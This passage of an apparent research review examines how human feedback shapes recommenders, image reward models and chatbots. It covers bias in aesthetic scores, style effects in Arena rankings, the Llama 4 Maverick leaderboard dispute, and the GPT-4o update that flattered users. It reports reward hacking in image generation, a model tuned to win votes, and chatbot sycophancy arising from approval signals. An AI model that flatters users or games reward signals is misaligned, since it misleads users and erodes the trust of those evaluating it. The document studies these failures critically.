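Other results are less favourable to watch time. In Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), engineers compared their earlier rules for guessing people's interests with survey answers. Users agreed with the rules on only 48.3% of the videos identified as good matches. A model trained on the surveys reached 63.2%. Meta doesn't say how far the earlier rules depended on watch time. *CLEAR* (2026) separates time from interest more directly. On Instagram Reels, videos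 that matched people's declared interests received more likes than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), yet people spent 10% less time on them. The matched videos may have been shorter, so this doesn't prove that time was misleading, but a recommender that maximised time alone would have shown fewer of them.

What people watch also depends on what they are offered. In a 15-person trial described in *Compass*, people whose feeds followed their stated wishes spent a larger share of their viewing time on videos they had asked for. They had watched other videos partly because their earlier feeds offered them.

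Watch time thus seems to work better for choosing between two videos than for deciding how long someone should keep watching. Time and approval mostly agree in the satisfaction surveys, which cover single videos, but the connection is weak in Ahmed's regret ratings, which cover whole sessions.

Regret has its own biases, though. Ahmed and colleagues cite research finding that in the short term people regret what they did more than what they failed to do, and that the reverse is true in the long term. People surveyed just after closing an app will therefore tend to report regret about watching. They may also feel they ought to regret an evening of videos, even if they needed the rest.

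Regret depends on what the person imagines they would have done instead. In Kleinberg's model, W is the value of that alternative. The user of the moreish feed, who watched seven videos and gained 0.5, had an alternative worth 1 per video. If the real alternative was staring out of a bus window, and W was only 0.5, the same seven videos brought a benefit of 4. Someone who imagines they would have been learning Spanish may regret a session that was actually the best use of a dull half-hour. The limits in Allcott's experiment are less open to this objection, because people set them in advance and then experienced whatever they did instead.

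## Quick image ratings and the look of generated pictures

When people rate a picture, they answer a question directly, whereas their video viewing has to be interpreted. Developers have used millions of these ratings to shape image generators, which turn written prompts into pictures. The raters judged individual pictures with a click or a number, and their ratings now influence the faces and scenes that generators produce by default.

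### How a taste score works

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, introduced an early and influential taste score, the LAION aesthetics predictor. Schuhmann is a German schoolteacher who founded LAION, a non-profit that publishes free datasets for AI. The predictor builds on CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts a picture into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. The predictor multiplies each number e by a weight w and adds up the results:

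score = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the scores come close to people's 1-to-10 ratings. The weights reflect the raters' taste, but the predictor can reward only what CLIP's embeddings capture. A bias in the scores can therefore come from the ratings, the embeddings or both.

Schuhmann wrote that the raters said how much they liked each image. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the three sets of ratings and found this was true of only two.

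| Dataset | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photos | Members of an English-language photo contest site | 210 | A photo's merit within a themed contest |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 | How much they liked it |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images | 18 volunteers | 1.5 | How much they liked it |

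Photos in contests about unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower marks, so the predictor may have learned to treat a grim subject as a flaw. In the second dataset, the 50 most active people gave 87% of the ratings. More complex models predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann chose the simple one because he preferred the way it sorted LAION's pictures.

LAION then scored 2.37 billion captioned pictures from the web. About 600 million received at least 5, and the makers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on these. Only 625,000, or about one in 3,800, received at least 6.5, a cut-off researchers often use to select high-quality images.

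Strict cut-offs magnify small differences in average score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and landscapes score a fifth of a standard deviation higher than still lifes on average. A cut-off at the still lifes' average keeps 50% of them and 58% of the landscapes. If the cut-off is strict enough to keep only one still life in 2,000, it keeps one landscape in 1,000, twice the rate.

### Which art scores highly

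Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 came from the museum's Egyptian or Islamic departments, or from its department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. The researchers conclude that the predictor judges art by white Western tastes.

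However, the medium may explain much of this result. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects did. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects wherever the objects come from. A fairer test of regional bias would compare paintings from different regions.

The evidence on style is stronger, because the researchers also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western visual art. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. One would expect a predictor trained on ratings of mostly photographs to score realistic pictures higher, but the researchers did not check this explanation by refitting the predictor to other people's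 ratings.

In LAION's own collection, pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes a team of developers who also found that the predictor strongly favoured women, as well as blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes one response, which was to use quality scores only to discard extremely poor images, because a blur that lowers the score may be a deliberate artistic choice.

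### Learning from choices between pictures

Later reward models learn from comparisons, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula or a close relative, and their scores depend on the prompt as well as the picture. Three of the best known asked people different questions:

- **PickScore** learned from anonymous users of a web app, who typed a prompt, saw two pictures and clicked the one they personally preferred.
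- **Human Preference Score (HPS)** learned from annotators who ranked pictures by a mixture of personal appeal, quality and match to the prompt. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) puts the data for version 2 at 798,000 choices over 433,760 pairs.
- **ImageReward** learned from 137,000 comparisons by annotators who first scored each picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness.

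PickScore and HPS version 2 started from CLIP, and ImageReward from BLIP, a similar network.

The selection of raters can narrow the taste further. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% of the annotators for HPSv3, the newest version, were between 18 and 40. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. These rules remove careless votes along with pictures that people disagree about.

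As with chatbots, developers can train a generator on the finished score or keep the best picture from a batch. Many generators turn random noise into a picture, so developers can also adjust the noise without changing the generator. Software can calculate which small change to the noise would raise the score, make that change and repeat.

In Krea 2, a general aesthetic reward model was the main influence on the final stage of training. Lee and colleagues found that rewarding only beauty and following the prompt could lead to reward hacking, with pictures that looked fine at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. They added another reward model to detect such errors.

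### From attractive faces to altered prompts

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces one preference from people's ratings to generated pictures. The researchers asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces by either image quality or aesthetic preference. They described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Participants then rated how attractive they found each face.

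The researchers then compared only the two real photographs in each set, to rule out differences between real and generated images. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked to follow their aesthetic preference. However, the researchers assumed the real photographs were equally good. Better lighting could have made a photograph look both higher in quality and more flattering.

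Mannering and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores showed the same preference. They edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 traits at a time, to produce 16,000 images. For four of the five reward models trained on choices, attractiveness was the trait most strongly correlated with the score. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it was 0.30, and three other traits were more strongly correlated with the score.

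These figures come from edits designed to change attractiveness, so they overstate its importance in ordinary pictures. On real photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two datasets, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. Across pictures from five generators, the correlations for the four most affected reward models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35.

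A modest influence on the score can have a large effect when software maximizes the score. The researchers prompted the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate model estimated the results' attractiveness at an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of adjusting the noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, the average for the same prompt was 0.87. In another test, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion on HPSv2.1's scores, and its faces became more attractive, younger and more often female.

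PickScore and HPSv2.1 probably acquired their preference for attractive faces from people's choices, because attractiveness was not among the five traits that most affected CLIP's own scores. The LAION predictor did not favour attractive faces either. Mannering and colleagues treat it as a model without human preference data, but it did learn from human ratings, so its result suggests that training on ratings of pictures in general doesn't always teach a model to reward attractive people.

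The researchers suggest that ImageReward was less affected because its annotators' instructions emphasised fidelity. This fits their experiment, though ImageReward also started from a different network.

### Sex, race and skin tone

Different sets of choices can push a generator in opposite directions. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (*From Preferences to Prejudice*, 2025) sorted pairs of pictures by the activity shown, such as baking or running, and checked whether annotators more often chose the man or the woman. In the data behind HPSv2.0, annotators favored men in 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's data, they favored women in 11 of 18, though that split could easily be chance.

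The researchers then scored generated pictures of men and women doing the same things. CLIP scored women higher by 0.07 standard deviations. HPSv2.0, which is CLIP after further training on people's choices, scored men higher by 0.60. That shift is good evidence that HPSv2.0 learned a bias from the ratings. PickScore hardly differed from CLIP, so its slight preference for women may have come from the embeddings.

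Finally, they tuned a video generator to each reward model and prompted it to show people without specifying their sex. Before tuning, about 90% of the people it showed were men.

| Reward model | Preference for men in its scores (standard deviations) | Men in the tuned videos |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

Two of the reward models scored women slightly higher, and tuning the generator to them brought the videos much closer to an even split. A bias in a reward model can therefore offset one already in the generator, and this effect can't be seen from the reward model's scores alone.

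Pictures can include more women and still portray them badly. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted an image generator's starting noise to raise the pictures' PickScore. The share of pictures that a classifier labelled sexually suggestive or explicit rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, even though the prompts described everyday scenes, such as a person holding a cellphone. The audit did not examine the votes used to train PickScore, so it can't show whether the web app's users had favoured such pictures.

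Abdel Magid and colleagues also started from pictures of non-white people, using neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". After they adjusted the noise to raise the HPS score, a classifier labelled 89% of the people in the pictures white. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Because CLIP learned from captions rather than votes, its 36% suggests that part of the effect comes from the embeddings or the generator. The higher figures for the other two suggest that preference training adds to it. When the researchers lowered the scores instead, the people mostly remained non-white, so disturbing the noise doesn't by itself explain the change.

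But Cai and colleagues found no preference for white people in HPSv2.0, which scored pictures of them slightly lower than pictures of the average group. The two audits used different pictures and prompts, and their results may not apply to others.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows how much a model's apparent preference for skin tone can depend on the pictures used to test it. Xu lightened or darkened only the skin in each picture, in small steps. On 54 generated pictures, the LAION predictor clearly favoured darker skin. On 210 real faces, this preference disappeared. The predictor scored photographs close to the original highest and penalised changes in either direction. Changing the lightness of the background lowered scores similarly. Some reward models retained small preferences on the real faces, with PickScore favouring darker skin and HPSv2 lighter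 skin. Skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, so these results don't contradict the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues.

None of these audits tested whether the scores favour signs of wealth, such as expensive clothes or furniture. The mixed results from Verő's household photos concerned Twitter's cropper, which learned from gaze, not ratings.

### Would the raters endorse the result?

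None of the audits asked raters whether they endorsed what the models had learned from them. The criticism that the LAION predictor has a "male gaze" comes from the researchers, not the raters. According to Taylor and colleagues, the contest photographers did not agree to the use of their votes. The volunteers who rated the other two datasets did agree to the use of their ratings, but this does not show that they approve of what the models learned.

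The instructions provide some indirect evidence. Someone who favours attractive faces when asked to rank photographs by image quality has made a mistake by the standard of the task, and most people would probably accept the correction. If they are asked which picture they personally prefer, favouring an attractive face is an honest answer. The same choice can therefore be an unendorsed bias in one dataset and a sincere preference in another. The two are hard to tell apart in HPS because its instructions covered both personal appeal and quality.

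A simple, direct test would be to show raters the pictures a generator produced for the same prompts before and after tuning, explain that choices like theirs had caused the difference, and ask which version they would want other people to get. The "unattractive face" prompt would be a good one to try first.

### Liking a picture and wanting every picture to look like it

A person who prefers a Paris street scene to a Picasso has made no error, and an art historian's disapproval doesn't turn that preference into a bias. This is a good reason not to treat every popular style as a fault. But it only defends the person's liking for a picture, and developers use the rating to decide what other pictures should look like.

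Ratings of single pictures don't show how much variety a person wants. Suppose someone gives sunsets 8 out of 10 and rainy streets 7. A generator optimized only for the highest score will draw a sunset whenever the prompt allows it, though the person might have wanted some of each. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues trained the part of Krea 2 that adds detail to users' prompts, it could settle into a single safe style that scored well, so they also rewarded it for varied pictures. When that reward was too small, the variety quickly disappeared.

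Averaging ratings across people can also penalize pictures that divide them. If half the raters give a strange picture 9 and the other half give it 3, it averages 6 and loses to a pleasant picture that everyone gives 7, even though half the raters prefer the strange one. In the photo contest data, the pictures that most divided voters were often unconventional, but the LAION predictor learned only from the averages.

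Guo and colleagues tested how reward models judge pictures when a user explicitly asks for something unpopular. They rewrote 300 prompts to request features such as poor lighting or negative emotions, then generated one picture from each original prompt and one from each rewritten prompt. They measured how often each reward model picked the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt, using another AI model's judgement as the answer key. CLIP was right 91% of the time and PickScore 85%, but HPSv2.1 was right only 57% of the time and HPSv3 38%. Given CLIP's accuracy, HPSv2.1's errors probably came from its preference training. In a separate test with prompts describing anger, HPSv3 chose the angry face over the happy one only 19% of the time.

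The usual defence is that most people want attractive pictures, so a generator should produce them. Guo and colleagues accept this as a default but object when it overrides a user's request. In their tests, Google's Nano Banana made polished pictures from ordinary prompts and also followed requests for ugly or gloomy ones, which suggests that a generator can do both.

Mannering and colleagues propose a similar rule for faces, under which attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt mentions it. They subtracted an estimate of attractiveness from HPSv3's scores, which reduced the correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.09 on pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion. The correction works on existing scores, so it requires no new votes. But a user who types "a portrait of a woman" may want an attractive face without saying so, and the rule would ignore that preference.

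## Side-by-side votes and quick ratings of chatbot answers

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, also rests on choices between two outputs. It opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Because voters ask their own questions, they know what they wanted, while a paid annotator has to guess. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell whether the response they prefer is correct.

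### From votes to a leaderboard and training data

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier for reward models, but it gives each chatbot a single score, β, whereas a reward model scores each answer. Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. On the leaderboard's scale, a chatbot that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 64% of the votes between them.

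Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site discards about 10% of votes because they involve over-repeated prompts, and almost 4% because the user tried to make a model reveal its name. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and found two new biases in them: users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each. The correction for position is easier to justify than corrections for style, because hardly anyone would defend choosing an answer because it is on the left.

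The conversations are also useful for training, and Arena shares them with developers who test unreleased models on the site. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. When the team raised the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

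Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would climb the real leaderboard. The objection is fair because AI judges have their own preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that these preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### How style enters the score

In 2024 the academic group that ran the site added style to the formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives each difference in style its own term:

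P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature. For length, it starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and LMSYS then rescales it so that features can be compared. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra words count for a lot between two short answers and for little between two long ones. The coefficient γ, which the formula learns from the votes, is the effect of one unit of difference. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone, using an AI model to label the tone of each answer.

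| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Number of emoji | | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | | −0.043 |

Length matters most by far. One unit of extra length raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match to 56%. The small coefficients for layout are less certain than they look, because answers with lists and headings also tend to be longer. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

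Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern on a separate site. An answer 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the link.

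In Chen's data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

Tone in this sense is different from confidence, since a cheerful answer can be full of doubt. A textbook cited earlier warns that labellers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, but none of these formulas has a term for confidence. They don't count references either, so if a list of sources makes an answer look more authoritative than it is, the model's score still includes that benefit. References probably matter most when chatbots search the web. Arena went back to the unadjusted formula for web search in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

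### How a ranking reverses

Suppose a model called Terse answers in 200 words and a model called Wordy in 600, and Wordy wins 55% of the votes between them. If the rating model has no terms for style, Wordy leads by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, which is about 35 points on the leaderboard.

The relative difference in length is (600 − 200)/(600 + 200), or 0.5. Suppose this comes to two units after rescaling. Length then accounts for 2 × 0.249, or 0.50, which is more than Wordy's lead. After adjustment, Terse leads by 0.30, or about 52 points, and the formula predicts that Terse would win 57% of votes if both wrote answers of the same length.

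No one could estimate the effect of length from these two models alone, because Wordy's answers are always longer. LMSYS could estimate it because real models' answers vary in length, so the difference in length between the same two models changes from one comparison to the next.

Adjusting for style changed the order of several models that were prominent at the time.

| Model | Leaderboard | Rank from votes alone | Rank after adjustment |
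|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | LMSYS, 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | LMSYS, 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LMSYS, 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | LMSYS, 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scale AI, 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Scale AI, 2025 | 2 | 1 |

Adjusting for a feature with a small coefficient can still change a model's rank a lot if the model's style is unusual. Adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for layout alone raised it to 8th.

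### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an arena score of 1417, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the model in the arena was a different version from the one Meta had released, tuned for conversation. Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many users assumed it was the public one, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Neowin reported that when the unmodified model entered the arena, it ranked below rivals that were months old. The public model ranked 15th of 101 at its release on an index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* that combines a range of other benchmarks.

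LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's match-ups. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Asked for comment, Meta said it experiments with many versions.

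The emoji probably didn't win the votes, though they were the most obvious difference. Chen and colleagues found that the number of emoji made almost no difference once they had accounted for length, layout and tone. The experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking when they adjusted for all of these together, which suggests that its length and cheerfulness helped it win votes.

The dispute is weaker evidence about what voters endorse. People objected that Meta had entered one model and released another. This doesn't mean voters regretted their votes. Some may have preferred the chatty version and wanted Meta to release it.

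Singh and colleagues then reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. A developer who tests many versions and publishes the best score can gain in two ways. First, some versions will score too high by chance, even if the models are identical. Arena estimated this gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. Second, if the versions really differ, the developer can pick the one people vote for most. Arena argued that any lasting gain must therefore come from a better model, and LMArena called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people.

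Arena is right that a lead gained by luck fades, but a version that won by writing more would keep its lead, because new voters like long answers as much as earlier voters did. A lasting gain shows that people keep voting for a model, but not whether its answers are better.

The operators tightened their rules. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) had already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. Under the current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who puts a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the public version. If the two differ, Arena removes it until it can retest the model. Since September 2025, scores based on pre-release votes have carried a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes arrive.

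Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private score and capping the number of private versions, for example at three. Arena still lets developers test several versions and gives them the results privately. The rules now deter developers from releasing a different model from the one they tested, but developers can still tune a model to please voters if they release that same model.

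In June 2026 Arena also opened a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. It uses signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval, rather than votes alone. This reduces the direct reward for a pleasant answer but brings back the ambiguity of implicit signals, since a person may download a file without checking its quality.

### Quick approval and careful judgement

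Researchers could test the effect of haste directly by having the same people judge the same two answers twice, once within seconds and once after checking the facts. The closest experiments each do only part of this.

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers and experts to compare answers with deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Models at that time made cruder errors than current ones do, so today's errors may be harder to notice.

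The effort a rating takes also affects its accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's readings of carbon emissions from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong readings than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so paying raters to be careful may not work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Judging a chatbot's account of an unfamiliar subject is presumably harder, because these participants had the right answer in front of them.

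*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, a Microsoft Research study, shows approval and quality moving in opposite directions. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 workers to write two briefs with an AI assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working for a client. For the first brief, 153 workers had an assistant that asked questions before it wrote anything. One panel asked about the brief's purpose, its readers and the result they wanted, and a second broke the task into parts. The other 144 workers had an ordinary chat window beside their document. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief.

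The panels improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random brief written with the panels would score higher than a random one written without them about 58% of the time. An advantage of 0.21 standard deviations remained in the second brief, after the panels were removed. Yet people who had used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also reported a higher mental load and spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others.

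Style also affected the scoring of these briefs. The AI model GPT-5.4 did most of the scoring, and headings influenced its scores on a first pass. Headings were more common in briefs written with the panels, so the researchers removed all formatting and scored the briefs again. Human raters also judged 107 of the briefs and found a larger improvement, 0.44 points on a four-point scale, compared with the AI judge's 0.07 for the same briefs. But the human raters saw the formatting, so headings may account for some of the extra improvement. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the raters found the largest gain in the feasibility of the proposals.

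The lower ratings may have been reasonable, since the panels added more than 11 minutes for a modest gain and a busy worker might refuse that trade. However, participants rated the assistant without knowing how their briefs had scored, so their ratings could reflect the effort but not the full benefit. A developer who trained an assistant on these ratings would learn to remove the panels. To find out whether people endorse that choice, the researchers could show participants the extra time and the improvement, then ask which assistant they would want for their next brief.

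In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one chatbot different instructions, some of which encouraged flattery. The version told to put accuracy first kept to the right answer most often when challenged, but users found it less respectful and less satisfying. These results need more caution because the accuracy figures came from a benchmark, while the ratings came from conversations about matters of opinion, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so users may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its accuracy.

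### Is clear layout a bias?

People have good reasons to like headings and lists, which make it easier to find things in a long answer. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues described at the start, human judges mostly agreed with reward models that preferred lists. Removing every effect of layout from a ranking would also remove something readers probably endorse. LMSYS similarly concedes that a longer answer may be better when the length comes from explaining its reasoning step by step.

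The concession can change which chatbot wins. In the example of Terse and Wordy, the formula attributed 0.50 to length and put Terse 52 points ahead. If half of that 0.50 came from useful detail, the correction should remove only the other half, and Terse would lead by about 8 points. If all of it came from useful detail, Wordy's original lead of 35 points would stand. The votes alone can't show how much came from useful detail.

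The right adjustment also depends on how the ranking will be used. Scale AI noticed that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text where other models' answers had headings and lists. Adjusting for layout alone moved o3 from 9th place to 5th. A company that plans to add its own formatting should use the adjusted ranking, but someone who will read the answers as they are has reason to prefer the unadjusted one, because an unbroken block of text is harder to use.

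A single coefficient for each feature can't capture how the feature's value depends on the request. Sarcasm is a fault in medical advice but is what a user wants after typing "roast me". Extra length helps in a tutorial but gets in the way when someone has asked for the date of an event. Loading time is different because few people would endorse a preference for waiting.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Such a trial could show people the same answer with and without headings, ask them to vote, and test what they had understood. If the headings helped readers find the facts, the ranking should keep that part of their effect on votes. The case for subtracting the effect would be much stronger if readers voted for the version with headings but understood no more.

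## Thumbs, hearts and return visits in chat assistants

Companies that run chat assistants can learn what people like from their own users, who press thumbs-up, add hearts to messages and come back the next day. In 2025 OpenAI and Meta each described the results of training chatbots on such reactions. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered people, and Meta found that one version of its assistant said goodbye too often.

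### How the GPT-4o update came to flatter people

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such a model on several reward signals at once. Some reward correctness or safety, and others reward answers that users like. Engineers choose how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer training data and changes to the chatbot's memory. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users even when they are wrong.

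A hypothetical example shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.28 − 0.18, or 0.10 points. Engineers then add other rewards that score both answers equally, reducing the main reward's weight to 0.4 and leaving the thumbs reward's at 0.3. The flattering answer now leads by 0.18 − 0.16, or 0.02 points. Adding only the thumbs reward or only the other rewards would have left the candid answer ahead. As with the bonus for lists, even a tiny lead can change how the model usually replies.

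OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the real weights or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### The version called HH

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, asks experienced staff to chat with the model, and tries it on a small share of users. This last step is an A/B test, which compares those users' ratings, choices between answers and usage with those of people using the existing version. By OpenAI's account, the automated tests looked good and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the update, but some staff testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

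For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

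The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which according to the article happened before the launch decision. If the employees are right, the company had a more precise warning than its account suggests.

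OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

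That version, called GG inside the company, had the problem too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained on X that recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI had also relied on user approval before the April thumbs reward. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that the company had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using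 the signals because the model was popular, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make it unsafe.

### Choosing a model by return visits

Neither OpenAI nor its employees said the company had trained HH directly on return visits, but return visits can influence a model without ever being a training reward. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that a company that releases an update only if more users come back is in effect carrying out one step of reinforcement learning, because it keeps the changes that increase return visits and discards the rest.

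Choosing between versions of a chat assistant by return visits could make it more flattering, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly flattery and return rates are correlated. Suppose a company tests five versions that differ at random and keeps the one with the highest return rate. On average, the winner's return rate will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of the five. If flattery and return rate have a correlation of 0.5 across versions, the winner will also be about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than average. Five such rounds, each starting from the last winner and with the same amount of variation, would add about 2.9 standard deviations of flattery, even though no one rewarded flattery in training.

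Real companies test fewer versions than a training run compares, and they also reject candidates for other reasons, so the pressure may be much weaker than this. Testing for sycophancy in each round would also limit the drift. OpenAI has since added such tests and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

### Hearts in Meta's assistant

Meta published far more detail about its own attempt. Users of its assistant can press and hold a message to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this an implicit signal, but it falls between an implicit signal and a quick rating. People send a heart on purpose, though they may mean it as thanks or a farewell rather than a judgement of the message.

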